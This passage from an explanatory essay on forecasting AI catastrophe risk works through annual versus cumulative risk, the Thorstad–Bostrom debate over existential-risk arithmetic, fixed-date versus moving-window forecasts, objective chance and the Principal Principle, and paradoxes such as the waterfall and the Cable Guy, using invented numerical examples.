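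AI may not fit the transition model this neatly. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may arrive through continuous advances rather than a single launch, though he thinks his conclusions would still hold. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) departs further from the model. It distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable system, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken economic and political structures until a society can't recover. If accumulative catastrophes are more likely, the annual risk could rise for decades without peaking.

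The history of nuclear weapons is another reason for caution. Their invention was a transition, but the danger since 1945 has come mostly from countries keeping arsenals, and it has risen and fallen with international politics. Someone who expects AI risk to behave the same way can accept the forecaster's view that annual risk will rise to 1% in 2031 and still doubt that it will fall to 0.2% in 2041.

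According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, humanity is passing through a period of unusually high risk, after which the risk will drop to a low level and stay there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, attribute the idea to Derek Parfit, Carl Sagan and Toby Ord, among others. On this view, technological progress has increased the danger, chiefly through nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and AI, and civilisation will either reach stability or perish.

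The hypothesis needs a reason for the risk to fall. One possible reason is growing wealth. Bostrom describes earlier work by Aschenbrenner in which society is already advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth might then improve the odds of long-term survival even if it made the next few years more dangerous. Another possible reason is AI itself, because a superintelligence that did what people wanted could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons.

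A forecaster can expect AI risk to rise without accepting the whole hypothesis. Predicting that annual risk will go up and never come down is equally coherent, though much gloomier over a long enough future.

### Thorstad's charge

People debating the value of preventing extinction have disagreed about how gloomy the outlook is. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that writers on the subject value reductions in cumulative risk when they should look at the risk per period.

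His main target is Bostrom's 2013 example. Suppose that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, each for a century. That makes 10^16 future lives. Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, would be worth at least a hundred million lives.

Thorstad considers the claim misleading, though not strictly false. A cut of 10^−8 has that value only if it applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. After such a cut, humanity must have at least a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long. If the risk is the same figure r in every century, this means that

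(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10^−8,

and r can be at most about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.) He points out that many *longtermists*, who give great moral weight to the distant future, put existential risk in this century at 15–20%. That is about a hundred thousand times higher. A cut that sounds negligible would therefore involve making every century about a hundred thousand times safer than they think this one is. Thorstad adds that people alive today may be able to reduce the risk in this century and the next few, but have little control over the risk a million centuries from now.

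The difference shows up if we apply the same cut of 10^−8 to this century alone and leave the risk at 20% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, its future then lasts an average of 1/0.2 = 5 centuries, counting this one. At a billion lives per century, the cut saves an average of 10^−8 × 5 × 10^9 = 50 lives, compared with a hundred million by Bostrom's reasoning.

The effect is milder when Thorstad reworks Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's cost estimates for a $250 billion programme that would lower the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its present level. Assuming a total existential risk of 20% per century and the highest of their three sets of estimates for biological risk, Thorstad finds that the programme costs $50 to $200 per year of life saved if it lowers biological risk in every future century. If it lowers the risk only in this century, it costs five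 times as much, or $250 to $1,000.

### The reply of December 2025

These calculations all use the same risk for every century, and Thorstad largely sets the time of perils aside in that paper. Cutting this century's risk by an amount d raises the chance of surviving the whole period by d × R, where R is the chance that humanity survives all the later centuries if it survives this one. With a constant 20% risk per century, R is about two in ten billion after only a hundred centuries. But if the risk falls almost to zero after this century, R could be one-half, and a small cut in this century's risk would do nearly as much good as Bostrom claimed.

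The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, bases his reply on this possibility. He accepts that small risks add up: even at 0.001% per thousand years, humanity would have only about a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years. But he thinks people should assign substantial credence to humanity reaching a state where extinction is practically impossible, perhaps with the help of advanced AI. He supposes, for illustration, a 10% chance that such a state can exist and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys humanity on the way there. Together, these figures divide the value of preventing extinction by 100. In Bostrom's example, a hundred million lives would become one million, still far more than 50.

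The reply works for the same reason that the woman who gave even odds to a 2% annual risk and no risk got 43% for the century instead of 63%. A person who is unsure about the level of risk has to average the chances of *survival* under each possibility, rather than calculate survival at the average risk. Over very long periods, the safest possibility contributes almost all of that average, even if it is unlikely. Two months earlier, Chappell (2025) had argued more generally in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high.

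A commenter on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* claims that the value of the future remains enormous even if the risk in the Nth century shrinks only in proportion to 1/N. Suppose the risk is 1/5 in this century, 1/6 in the next, and 1/7 in the one after. The chance of lasting ten million centuries is then about 4 in ten million, compared with effectively nothing at a constant 20%. But the average number of centuries that humanity survives over that span rises only from 4 to about 58. For the future to be enormously valuable, the population would also have to grow, or the risk would have to fall faster.

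Thorstad replied later in December with *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objecting that his critics assign convenient probabilities to the time of perils without giving new evidence for it. The versions that support very high values combine several strong claims. Existential risk must be very high now, at 10–20% per century, must drop within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and must then stay low, without exception, for a million or a billion years. Thorstad says that such a conjunction deserves a tiny probability unless someone argues for a larger one, because most of the countless rival stories about the distant future must be false.

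Chappell responded in the comments that he had been explaining how expected value works and had used 1% only as an illustration. He argued that Thorstad had earlier called the case for the time of perils "inconclusive", and that this was not enough reason to dismiss a possibility with so much at stake.

The critics are right about the mathematics. Anyone who uses a constant risk of 20% for ten million centuries is assuming that humanity will never find lasting safety, which is also a strong claim about the distant future. Thorstad is right that the factor of 100 in the December reply depends on two probabilities that its author simply assumed. The outcome depends on how likely a deep and permanent fall in risk is, which we can't work out from the formula for cumulative risk or the size of the possible future.

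For a claim such as "an AI catastrophe happens before 2051", the choice between annual and cumulative risk makes far less difference to the value of prevention. Suppose better safety work lowered our forecaster's annual risk for 2035 from 1% to 0.9% and changed nothing else. The cumulative risk by the end of 2050 would fall from 11.71% to 11.62%, a drop of 0.09 points, which is nearly as large as the 0.1-point cut in the annual risk.

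## Fixed dates and moving windows

At the start of 2027, the invented forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 6.2%, based on a risk of 0.1% in each of the first four years and 1% in each of the next six. By the start of 2031, if no catastrophe has happened and the forecaster has had no other news, each of the next ten years will carry a risk of 1%, so the answer to the same question will be 9.6%. The forecaster can work out both figures in 2027. They therefore expect to give a higher answer in four years without learning anything alarming, which the averaging rule seems to forbid.

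You can expect your estimate of the risk "within ten years" to rise without expecting to change your mind, because the period it covers will change. "Within ten years" means 2027 to 2036 if someone asks in 2027, and 2031 to 2040 if they ask in 2031. The later window drops 2027 to 2030, when the risk is 0.1% a year, and adds 2037 to 2040, when it is 1% a year. Similarly, if a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, and on Tuesday that there is a 10% chance, they may not have changed their mind, because the first forecast was for Tuesday and the second was for Wednesday.

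A *fixed-date claim* covers a period set by the calendar, such as "an AI catastrophe happens before 2051". It stays the same claim no matter when someone makes it. A *moving-window claim*, such as "an AI catastrophe happens within ten years", covers a period that starts when someone makes it, so the same words make a different claim in a different year. Here are the forecaster's answers to two questions of each kind, assuming no catastrophe and no other news before 2031.

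| Question | Answer at the start of 2027 | Answer at the start of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be an AI catastrophe in the next year? | 0.1% | 1% |
| Within ten years? | 6.2% | 9.6% |
| Before 2037? | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| Before 2051? | 11.7% | 11.4% |

At the start of 2027, "within ten years" and "before 2037" cover the same period, so the forecaster gives them the same probability of catastrophe. Four years later, the ten-year probability has risen by about half, while the probability for before 2037 has fallen slightly. The figure for 2051 has also fallen, because four of the years in which a catastrophe could have happened have passed safely.

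The critic treated a difference between two years as a change of mind. In 2027 the forecaster can estimate, at the same time, that the risk is 0.1% for 2027 and 1% for 2031. Their credence would change only if they later gave a different probability to the same claim. The rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* restricts only what they can expect that later probability to be.

In practice, people get news, and then a moving-window figure changes for two reasons at once. Suppose a new system alarms the forecaster, who in 2031 answers 15% instead of 9.6%. The ten-year figure has risen by 8.8 points since 2027. Of those points, 3.4 come from the change of window, which the forecaster foresaw, and 5.4 come from a change of mind.

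The averaging rule still applies to the change of mind. In 2027, the answers the forecaster thinks they might give in 2031 must average 9.6% across the cases in which the world reaches 2031 without a catastrophe. If they expected to answer 15% on average, they should already think that the years from 2031 to 2040 carry a 15% risk.

### The forecast for one named year

"The risk next year" is a moving-window figure, while "the risk in 2035" covers a fixed year. Our forecaster thinks 2035 will be ten times as dangerous as 2027, but this gives them no reason to expect to revise the 2035 figure upwards later.

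"2035 will be more dangerous than 2027" and "2035 will be more dangerous than I now think" sound similar and are easy to confuse. The first is an ordinary forecast. Nobody can sensibly believe the second about their own best estimate, since believing it would be a reason to change the estimate.

Even a coherent person can expect their estimate of annual risk to change on average, because that estimate is conditional on no earlier catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks advanced AI is equally likely to prove dangerous or harmless, and will find out which at the start of 2031. If it is dangerous, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe between 2031 and 2034, and a 10% chance of one in 2035 if none has happened by then. If it is harmless, there is no risk in any year.

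Before finding out, this person gives the world a 90% chance of reaching 2035 safely, which is the average of 80% and 100%. There is a 40% chance that AI is dangerous *and* the world reaches 2035. So, on the supposition that the world gets there, the chance that AI is dangerous is 40/90, or 44.4%, and the annual risk for 2035 is

44.4% × 10% = 4.4%.

Once the person has the news, the annual risk for 2035 will be either 10% or zero. These are equally likely, so the person can expect, on average, to raise their figure for 2035 from 4.4% to 5%.

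The average comes out too high because it gives full weight to the bad news, even though a catastrophe happens before 2035 in a fifth of the worlds where the news is bad. Among the worlds that reach 2035 without a catastrophe, the news is bad in 44.4% and good in 55.6%, and the average is again 4.4%. A figure conditional on no earlier catastrophe stays the same on average only across the cases without one.

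The plain claim "an AI catastrophe happens in 2035" needs no such adjustment. The person's credence in it is 4% before the news and either 8% or zero afterwards, which again averages 4%. The gap between the two kinds of figure is large only when an earlier catastrophe is fairly likely and the same evidence is relevant to both periods. There is no gap for our forecaster, who treats the annual risks as known.

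### Objective chance

One explanation of the critic's mistake doesn't mention dates, and it is too permissive. On this view, risk is a fact about the world, like the strength of a bridge, while credence is a fact about a person. The averaging rule is about credences, so it doesn't rule out expecting the risk itself to rise. This gives the right verdict on annual risk, but the same reasoning would also allow incoherent forecasts.

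The explanation uses what philosophers call *chance*, the objective probability of an event at a given time, whatever anyone believes about it. Chances can change. *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) gives the example of a uranium atom in a reactor. The chance that it decays before a certain time goes up when other atoms in the reactor begin to decay. Once that time has passed, the chance is either 1 or 0.

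The philosopher David Lewis (not the Lewis who wrote about predictable forecasts) connected chance to credence in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) with what he called the *Principal Principle*. Its simplest form is that if you are certain a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, your credence in heads should be 50%. Lewis imagines that you also know the coin's centre of mass is off to one side, it has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and duplicate coins have landed heads in about 90% of thousands of tosses. If you somehow remain sure that the chance of heads this time is 50%, he says, your credence should still be 50%. These facts are relevant to the outcome only because they are evidence about the chance, and you are already certain of the chance.

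Evidence that bears on an outcome only in this way is *admissible*. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* uses a crystal ball to illustrate inadmissible evidence. Someone who has seen the coin land heads in a reliable crystal ball should be almost certain of heads, even if they know the chance is 50%.

Let A be a claim and let ch(A) be its chance at some time t. For someone whose evidence is admissible at t, the principle is

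P(A | ch(A) = x) = x.

In Briggs's version, t can be any time, including a future time. Let A be "an AI catastrophe happens before 2051" and let t be the start of 2031. A person in 2027 without a crystal ball knows only things that are admissible in 2031. The averaging then works as it did for Reflection, with the later chance in place of the later credence. The person's present credence in A is the average of the chances A might have in 2031, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

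Suppose you think there is a one-in-five probability that the chance of a catastrophe before 2051 will stand at 20% in 2031, and that otherwise it will stand at 5%. Your credence today should be

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%.

The adviser who said 8% but expected to say 20% by 2031 can't defend the forecast by explaining that the 8% is an opinion and the 20% is the real danger. Anyone who expects that in 2031 the real danger of a catastrophe before 2051 will be 20% on average should already be 20% confident that one will happen before 2051.

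The averaging rule can apply to chances as well as to people's opinions. *Lewis on chance*, a set of seminar notes, suggests taking it as an axiom that later chances come from earlier ones by conditionalizing on the history in between. If so, the present chance of an event is the average of its possible later chances, weighted by how likely each is now. For example, the chance that the uranium atom decays before midnight will jump if its neighbours start to decay and fall if they don't, but the weighted average of those two later chances equals the present chance.

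So whether a probability can be expected to drift depends on whether the claim has a fixed date, not on whether the probability is an objective chance or a person's credence. Even objective chances have no expected drift when the date is fixed, while a credence can drift predictably when the window moves, as the forecaster's did when it rose from 6.2% to 9.6%.

Philosophers have found a problem with the Principal Principle, but it doesn't support the tempting explanation. The problem arises if, as Lewis thought, chances depend on the overall pattern of events in the world, including future events. Briggs describes Lewis's example of radioactive tritium, which has a half-life of 12.26 years. There is a tiny chance that far more tritium will exist in future than ever has before, and that all of it will decay within minutes. If that happened, the overall pattern would give tritium a much shorter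 half-life, and today's chances would not be what we took them to be. So, supposing that today's chances are what we take them to be, the principle requires a small credence in this future, while logic requires a credence of zero.

Lewis eventually replaced the principle with a variant that uses the chance of an event given the true theory of chance. A person's credence in a fixed-date claim is still an average of the values this conditional chance might have later, so they still can't expect their credence to rise or fall.

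Someone could also reasonably doubt that a one-off event such as an AI catastrophe has an objective chance. They would then have no objective risk to contrast with credence.

### Inflation, wheat and volatility

Economists needed the same distinction to check whether forecasters use information well. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2008) credit William Nordhaus with introducing the relevant concepts in 1987, for what economists call *fixed-event* forecasts. *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates, 2003) explains the idea with two surveys about inflation in Britain.

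The bank Merrill Lynch surveyed about 70 fund managers every month. It might first ask them to forecast inflation for a date two years away, then ask about the same date every month until that date was only a month away. The polling company Gallup asked every month for a forecast of inflation twelve months ahead, so the date moved forward a month with each survey. Forecasts like Gallup's are called *rolling-event* forecasts.

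Rolling-event forecasts can change predictably. Suppose a government announces in January 2027 that it will raise sales tax in June 2028. A forecast made that month of inflation over the next twelve months runs to January 2028, so it leaves out the tax rise. The same forecast made in July 2027 runs to July 2028 and includes it. In January, people can already predict that the twelve-month forecast will rise by July, even though no one has to change their forecast for the year to July 2028.

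Bakhshi and colleagues point out that rolling-event data contain no record of past revisions. To revise a forecast, someone has to answer the same question twice, and people in the Gallup survey got a new question every month. With fixed-event forecasts, economists can calculate the revision by subtracting last month's answer from this month's. A rational forecaster's expected revision is zero, and Nordhaus used this to test whether forecasters respond properly to news.

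Prices follow a similar pattern. The *spot price* of wheat is the price for immediate delivery. A *futures price* is the price buyers and sellers agree on today for delivery on a set date. Paul Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965) showed that, under fairly general assumptions, past changes in a futures price don't help predict its next change, and the expected gain from holding a contract is zero. He saw no conflict between this and a predictable spot price. *Do Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly?* (Aragon, Mehra and Wahal, 2018) quotes his remark that the spot price of wheat generally rises from the July harvest until the following spring, presumably because of storage costs, and then drops in June.

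The spot price of wheat works like a moving window, because wheat delivered in October and wheat delivered in March are different goods. Suppose a bushel costs $5.00 in October and traders expect it to cost $5.50 in March. Ignoring any risk premium, the October price of wheat for March delivery will already be about $5.50. Traders therefore expect the spot price to rise by 50 cents over the winter, but they expect no change in the price of March wheat. If they thought March wheat would sell for $5.80 by January, they would buy it now and push its price up to about $5.80.

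Aragon and colleagues tested Samuelson's idea on the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to fluctuate over the next 30 days. That 30-day window moves forward every day. The index is partly predictable because it tends to return towards its usual level after an extreme value. At the height of the financial crisis it reached 80.86, compared with an average of 18.57 from 2004 to 2017, and anyone could reasonably have expected it to fall.

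Traders can also buy futures contracts on the VIX, each for a set date. They can't buy the index and store it, as they could with wheat, so they can't make the usual trade that ties spot and futures prices together. Predictable movements in the index might therefore have made changes in the futures price predictable too. But Aragon and colleagues looked at the contracts' whole history from 2004 to 2017 and found that the level of the index didn't help to predict those changes over the next day, week or month. They found the same for a similar European index and its futures.

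These contracts did have an average trend, though, with those closest to their settlement date losing about 4.9% a month. Investors buy them as insurance against stock market turmoil and accept an average loss for the protection, as people do when they insure a house. Samuelson's paper also has a version of the theorem in which prices rise or fall by a constant average percentage. A credence contains no insurance premium, so this exception doesn't apply to a forecaster's honest estimate of AI risk, although it might apply to the price of a bet on it.

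### What "AI risk will rise" can mean

Suppose that at the start of 2030 someone asks our forecaster whether AI risk has gone up since 2027. There has been no catastrophe and no other news. The forecaster could truthfully answer that the risk is the same, since the annual risk is still 0.1%. They could also say that it has risen, because the risk over the next ten years has gone from 6.2% to 8.7%, or that it has fallen slightly, because the risk of a catastrophe before 2051 has gone from 11.7% to 11.4%. The forecaster's views haven't changed, and the three answers differ only in which years they cover.

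Predictions that AI risk *will* rise are ambiguous in the same way. The table lists the main things a speaker in 2027 might mean and shows whether the speaker can coherently expect each kind of rise.

| What the speaker means | Is it one claim at two times? | Can they coherently expect a rise, on average? |
|---|---|---|
| "A catastrophe is more likely in 2031, if none happens before then, than in 2027." | No | Yes |
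| "In 2031 I will give a higher figure for the next ten years." | No | Yes, if they already think those years are more dangerous |
| "If nothing is done, each year will be more dangerous than the last." | No | Yes |
| "If nothing is done by 2031, I will think a catastrophe before 2051 more likely than I do now." | Yes | Yes, but only in the cases where nothing is done |
| "The objective chance of a catastrophe before 2051 will be higher in 2031 than my credence in one is now." | Yes | No |
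| "In 2031 I will think a catastrophe before 2051 more likely than I do now." | Yes | No, if they trust their later judgment |

Warnings about AI often include or imply the condition "if nothing is done". Suppose a campaigner thinks the chance of a catastrophe before 2051 is 10% if governments adopt strict safety rules by 2031, and 20% if they don't. She thinks governments are as likely to adopt the rules as not, so her current credence in a catastrophe is 15%. She can coherently say "the risk will rise to 20% if nothing is done", even though the date is fixed, because the statement covers only the case where governments don't adopt the rules. If they do, her credence will fall to 10%.

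She would be making a mistake if she said 15% while being almost sure that governments will do nothing. If she puts the chance of inaction at 90%, her credence should already be

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19%,

which leaves only one more point for it to rise. A person who gives a moderate figure for AI risk, predicts that it will become much higher unless governments act, and has no hope that they will act, has not included their own pessimism in the figure.

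The condition can also change meaning over time. In 2027, "if nothing is done" means that nobody acts from 2027 onwards. In 2031, the same words will mean that nobody does anything beyond what governments and companies have done by then. A campaigner whose warning is milder in 2031 than in 2027 may have taken four years of safety work into account but not changed her mind about what would have happened without it.

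The critic's accusation is fair only against someone who expects their credence in a fixed-date claim to rise on average. Even then, "incoherent" may be the wrong word. Briggs argues that violating Reflection, the principle that your present credence should match the one you expect to have later, shows a kind of self-doubt rather than incoherence. A forecaster who says 8% for a catastrophe before 2051, and expects to say 20% in 2031, might defend the 8% by saying they expect to be caught up in a panic by then. But then they are predicting a panic, and their expected 20% gives no reason to think AI will be more dangerous.

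## How credence in a fixed claim moves as time passes

A forecaster can be almost certain that their credence in a fixed-date claim will fall, and still be right not to lower it today. At the start of 2027, our invented forecaster gives an AI catastrophe before 2051 a probability of 11.7%. They can already calculate that if no catastrophe has happened by the start of 2031, they will give it 11.4%. A critic who understands the averaging rule might ask why they don't say 11.4% now.

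The lower figure applies only if the world gets through those four years. The forecaster sees a 0.4% chance that it won't, in which case the claim will have come true and the right credence will be 100%. With one more decimal place, the average is

0.996 × 11.35% + 0.004 × 100% = 11.7%,

which is today's figure.

So the passage of time can be evidence even when there is no other news. In 2027, the forecaster thinks the world is certain to reach 2031 safely if no catastrophe is coming before 2051, and has a 96.6% chance of doing so if one is. Four years without a catastrophe are therefore slight evidence that none will happen before 2051. Here is how the forecaster's credence changes as more years pass without one.

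| Start of | Annual risk for that year | Credence in a catastrophe before 2051 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.1% | 11.7% |
| 2031 | 1% | 11.4% |
| 2036 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 2041 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 2046 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Each quiet year lowers the credence by a little less than that year's annual risk. The exact fall is the annual risk multiplied by one minus the new credence. The credence therefore falls fastest between 2031 and 2040, the years the forecaster considers most dangerous. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might think the forecaster was becoming less convinced of the danger, but the credence falls only because fewer of the dangerous years remain.

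If the annual risk is constant, the chance of *no* catastrophe in the remaining time equals the chance of none over the whole period, raised to the power of the fraction of the period that remains. Someone who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe over 30 years should, after 15 years without one, give a chance of 1 − 0.8^(1/2), or 10.6%, for the remaining 15.

Extinction would raise the credence to 100%, but nobody would be left to record the jump that balances the average, so survivors see only the decline. The forecaster expected an 88.3% chance of leaving exactly this record, so survivors in 2051 could not take the table as proof that the forecaster had exaggerated the danger and slowly backed down. If a reader began by thinking it equally likely that the forecaster's annual risks were right and that there was no risk at all, getting to 2051 safely should lower the reader's credence in the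 forecaster's view only from 50% to about 47%.

This steady decline is typical of claims with a deadline. A claim about who will win an election on a set day has no such drift, because waiting for the day uses up none of the chances. A claim that one thing will happen before another can drift either way. Suppose the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is 1%, and a summit in 2027 has a 50% chance of producing a treaty on AI. If the summit fails, the chance of a treaty is 4% in each later year. Once the summit has failed, the chance that a catastrophe comes before a treaty is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Before the summit, it is

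1% + 0.49 × 20% = 10.8%,

where 0.49 is the chance that 2027 brings neither a treaty nor a catastrophe. A year in which neither happens would nearly double this person's credence.

### Quiet years and the level of risk

The forecaster treats the annual risks as known, so quiet years only reduce the time left in which a catastrophe could happen. For someone who is unsure how dangerous AI is, quiet years are also evidence against the more dangerous possibilities. A person who thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% forever or 3% forever would put next year's risk at the average, 1.55%.

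The chance of getting through 20 years is 98.0% at the lower risk and 54.4% at the higher one. If the world does get through them, the chance that the higher risk is the true one falls to

54.4 / (54.4 + 98.0) = 35.7%,

and the figure for the following year falls to 0.357 × 3% + 0.643 × 0.1%, or 1.13%.

| Quiet years so far | Chance that the risk is 3% a year | Risk for the next year |
|---|---|---|
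| 0 | 50% | 1.55% |
| 10 | 43% | 1.34% |
| 20 | 36% | 1.13% |
| 50 | 19% | 0.64% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.24% |

The person can write out this table on the first day. If asked that day for the risk in the twenty-first year, given that the first twenty pass safely, they should answer 1.13%. As with the woman who was unsure whether the annual risk was 2% or nothing, the fall in the annual figure also lowers the cumulative one, which is 23.8% over 20 years, compared with 26.8% at a constant 1.55%.

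Survival is evidence for the lower risk, even though nobody would have been there to observe the alternative. This person thought in advance that the world was much more likely to survive at the lower risk, and conditionalization requires them to use that difference once they know it has survived. Even someone who rejects this reasoning has to accept the forecaster's drop from 11.7% to 11.35%, which follows from removing four years that have passed.

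A more practical objection is that quiet years with weak AI reveal little about strong AI. A safe record only counts against theories on which the record should have been worse. Suppose the person thinks it equally likely that the annual risk will stay at 0.1% forever or that it will stay at 0.1% until the end of 2040 and then rise to 3%. Both possibilities make a catastrophe equally unlikely before 2041, so the quiet years leave the odds between them at fifty-fifty. The person's estimate of the annual risk then jumps from 0.1% to 1.55% at the start of 2041, as they foresaw.

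### The waterfall

A credence can also have a predictable tendency to rise, even if the claim is probably false. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, suggested an example. You are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell you so. If there is one, you think it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you and will otherwise be small and harmless. Your present credence that you will die is

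0.8 × 10% = 8%.

When you reach the one-mile point, there is an 80% chance you will see no sign, and your credence will rise to 10%. There is a 20% chance you will see the sign, and your credence will fall to zero. The average is still 8%. You think you will probably survive, but also that the next piece of evidence will probably make you more afraid.

This happens because you find out whether there is a waterfall before you find out anything about its size. In the second mile, there is a 90% chance that the waterfall turns out to be small and your credence falls from 10% to zero. Your credence will therefore most likely rise modestly and then fall.

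If you could hear a big waterfall from far away, the expected rise might disappear. Suppose a big waterfall would be audible from the one-mile point half of the time, and a small one never would. If you then saw no sign and heard nothing, your credence would fall from 8% to 5.3%, because the silence would be evidence against a big waterfall. That outcome has a 76% chance, so your credence would be more likely to fall than to rise. Seeing no sign and hearing nothing would raise your credence only if a big waterfall would be audible less than about 22% of the time.

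A long car journey works the same way. Suppose you plan to leave at three o'clock, with a 10% chance the trip will fall through and, if you go, a 0.1% chance of an accident on the drive. In the morning, your credence that you will have an accident today is 0.09%. It climbs to 0.1% by three o'clock if nobody cancels, then declines during the drive as the remaining distance shrinks.

Many people think of AI roughly as the passenger thinks of the river. Suppose a woman gives advanced AI a 70% chance of arriving before 2051 and, if it does arrive, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before then. She sees no danger if it doesn't arrive, so her credence in a catastrophe before 2051 is 7%. If progress doesn't stall, she should expect her credence to rise towards 10% as the years go by. If AI disappoints, her credence will fall towards zero. She can coherently say "I will probably be more worried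 in ten years" without thinking that a catastrophe is likely.

But she can predict only a limited rise. Let q be her credence that advanced AI will arrive, r the chance of a catastrophe if it does, and s the chance if it doesn't. Her present credence is qr + (1 − q)s. Learning only that advanced AI is coming would take her to r, a rise of

(1 − q)(r − s).

With q at 70%, r at 10% and s at zero, the rise is 3 points. If she were 90% confident of advanced AI, her present credence would be 9%, and the rise would be only 1 point. The more confident she is that the technology is coming, the less its arrival should raise her credence. If she thinks it is more likely than not to arrive, learning that it has can at most double her credence, in line with the 1/x limit on large increases.

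Suppose advanced AI arrives and her credence is now 50%. Her earlier views implied 10% in that situation, so the arrival alone doesn't justify the extra 40 points. If the systems also behaved in alarming ways she had thought unlikely, that would be a good reason for the increase.

The waterfall also shows that her predicted rise depends on learning that advanced AI is coming before she learns much about whether it is safe. If researchers could settle most of the safety question by testing weaker systems, good results might reassure her more than continued progress alarmed her. Someone who thinks that the danger is probably not real, and that evidence of this will arrive early, should expect to become less worried.

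### Arrival dates that move away

People often state their views about AI as a date. They might say that their median for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, is 2033. This means they think AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. Their median can move later simply because AGI hasn't arrived yet.

A person might think that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it. At the start of 2027, they put the chance of its arriving within six years at 47% and within seven years at 52%, so their median falls in the seventh year, 2033. If 2027 passes without AGI, the same odds apply from a year later, and their median becomes 2034. They may go on saying "about seven years away" for as long as AGI fails to appear. This is coherent, though listeners may find it comical. It becomes suspicious after a while, because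 a 10% annual chance implies only a 12% chance of 20 years without AGI.

How quickly the median moves depends on the shape of the person's uncertainty. The table compares three people who learn nothing for five years except that AGI hasn't arrived.

| View at the start of 2027 | Median then | Median at the start of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2046, with each year equally likely | End of 2036 | Middle of 2039 |
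| 10% chance in each year that begins without AGI | 2033 | 2038 |
| Equally likely to be a 5% or a 30% chance in each such year | 2031 | 2041 |

Over five years, the last person's median moves ten years later. They began with substantial credence that AGI was easy, and five years without it have made that unlikely. They could have predicted this change in 2027, even though it looks to a critic like a failed prediction that they have quietly replaced. They could have said then, "My median is 2031, and if it hasn't happened by the start of 2032, I will say 2041."

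None of this violates the averaging rule, because the rule applies to credences and averages, and a median is neither. The person who sees a 10% chance each year expects AGI, on average, in the tenth year. If the first year passes without it, the average becomes the eleventh year. Since there is a 10% chance of its arriving in the first year, the average before that year is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10,

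so the average arrival year stays where it was. The median doesn't. It starts at year 7, and the same calculation for the following year gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.3.

Separating this slide from a real change of mind requires the person's whole earlier forecast, not only its median. The method is to remove the years that have passed, scale up the remaining chances so that they again add to 100%, and find the new median. This is the date the person would give if they had learned only that AGI hadn't arrived. Any difference between it and the date they actually give is a revision. If the 10%-a-year forecaster gave 2040 at the start of 2032, five of the seven years' movement would be slide and two would be revision. If they still gave 2033, that would be a five-year revision, because the slide alone would have moved their median to 2038.

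The forecasting site Metaculus publishes the median of its users' forecasts for when AGI will arrive. The same caution applies to comparing its 2025 and 2026 medians. If the median has moved later, that may be partly because a year has passed without AGI, and if it hasn't moved, forecasters may still have become more confident that AGI is near. The mix of forecasts also changes as new users join and others don't update their old forecasts, so some of any shift in the median may not come from anyone changing their mind.

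### The Cable Guy

The averaging rule faces a harder case when a person is *certain* that their credence will go down. The philosopher Alan Hájek described such a case in 2005. A man is coming to install your cable television. He will arrive after 8 a.m. and before 4 p.m., and every moment in between is equally likely. A friend offers you an even bet on whether the installer will come in the morning (up to noon) or in the afternoon. Your credence in "morning" is 50%, so neither side of the bet seems better.

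But he can't arrive at exactly 8, so a little of the morning will pass before he comes. During that time, your credence in "morning" will be below 50%, and you will wish you had bet on the afternoon. If you bet on the afternoon, you may never wish you had chosen the morning, since he might come in the afternoon. Hájek considered the principle that you shouldn't choose an option if you are certain that a rational later self will prefer the other, unless that is true of both. The principle tells you to bet on the afternoon, but the two bets are equally good, so Hájek concluded that the principle is false.

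The forecaster's credence in a catastrophe before 2051 behaves the same way. If they tracked it continuously, it would start to fall immediately after the start of 2027. They can be certain that they will be slightly less worried than they are now at some moment before any catastrophe. Why doesn't this oblige them to be less worried already?

Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff (2008), in *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox*, show that the average is unchanged at every particular time. At 10 a.m., for example, there is a 25% chance that the man has come, which would put your credence in "morning" at 100%. Otherwise, six hours are left and two of them are in the morning, so your credence is 1/3. The average is

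0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5.

You are certain that your credence will be below 50% at some time, but not at any particular clock time, because the man could always have come by then. *Van Fraassen's reflection principle* (Pruss, 2015) likewise states the averaging rule for a given future time.

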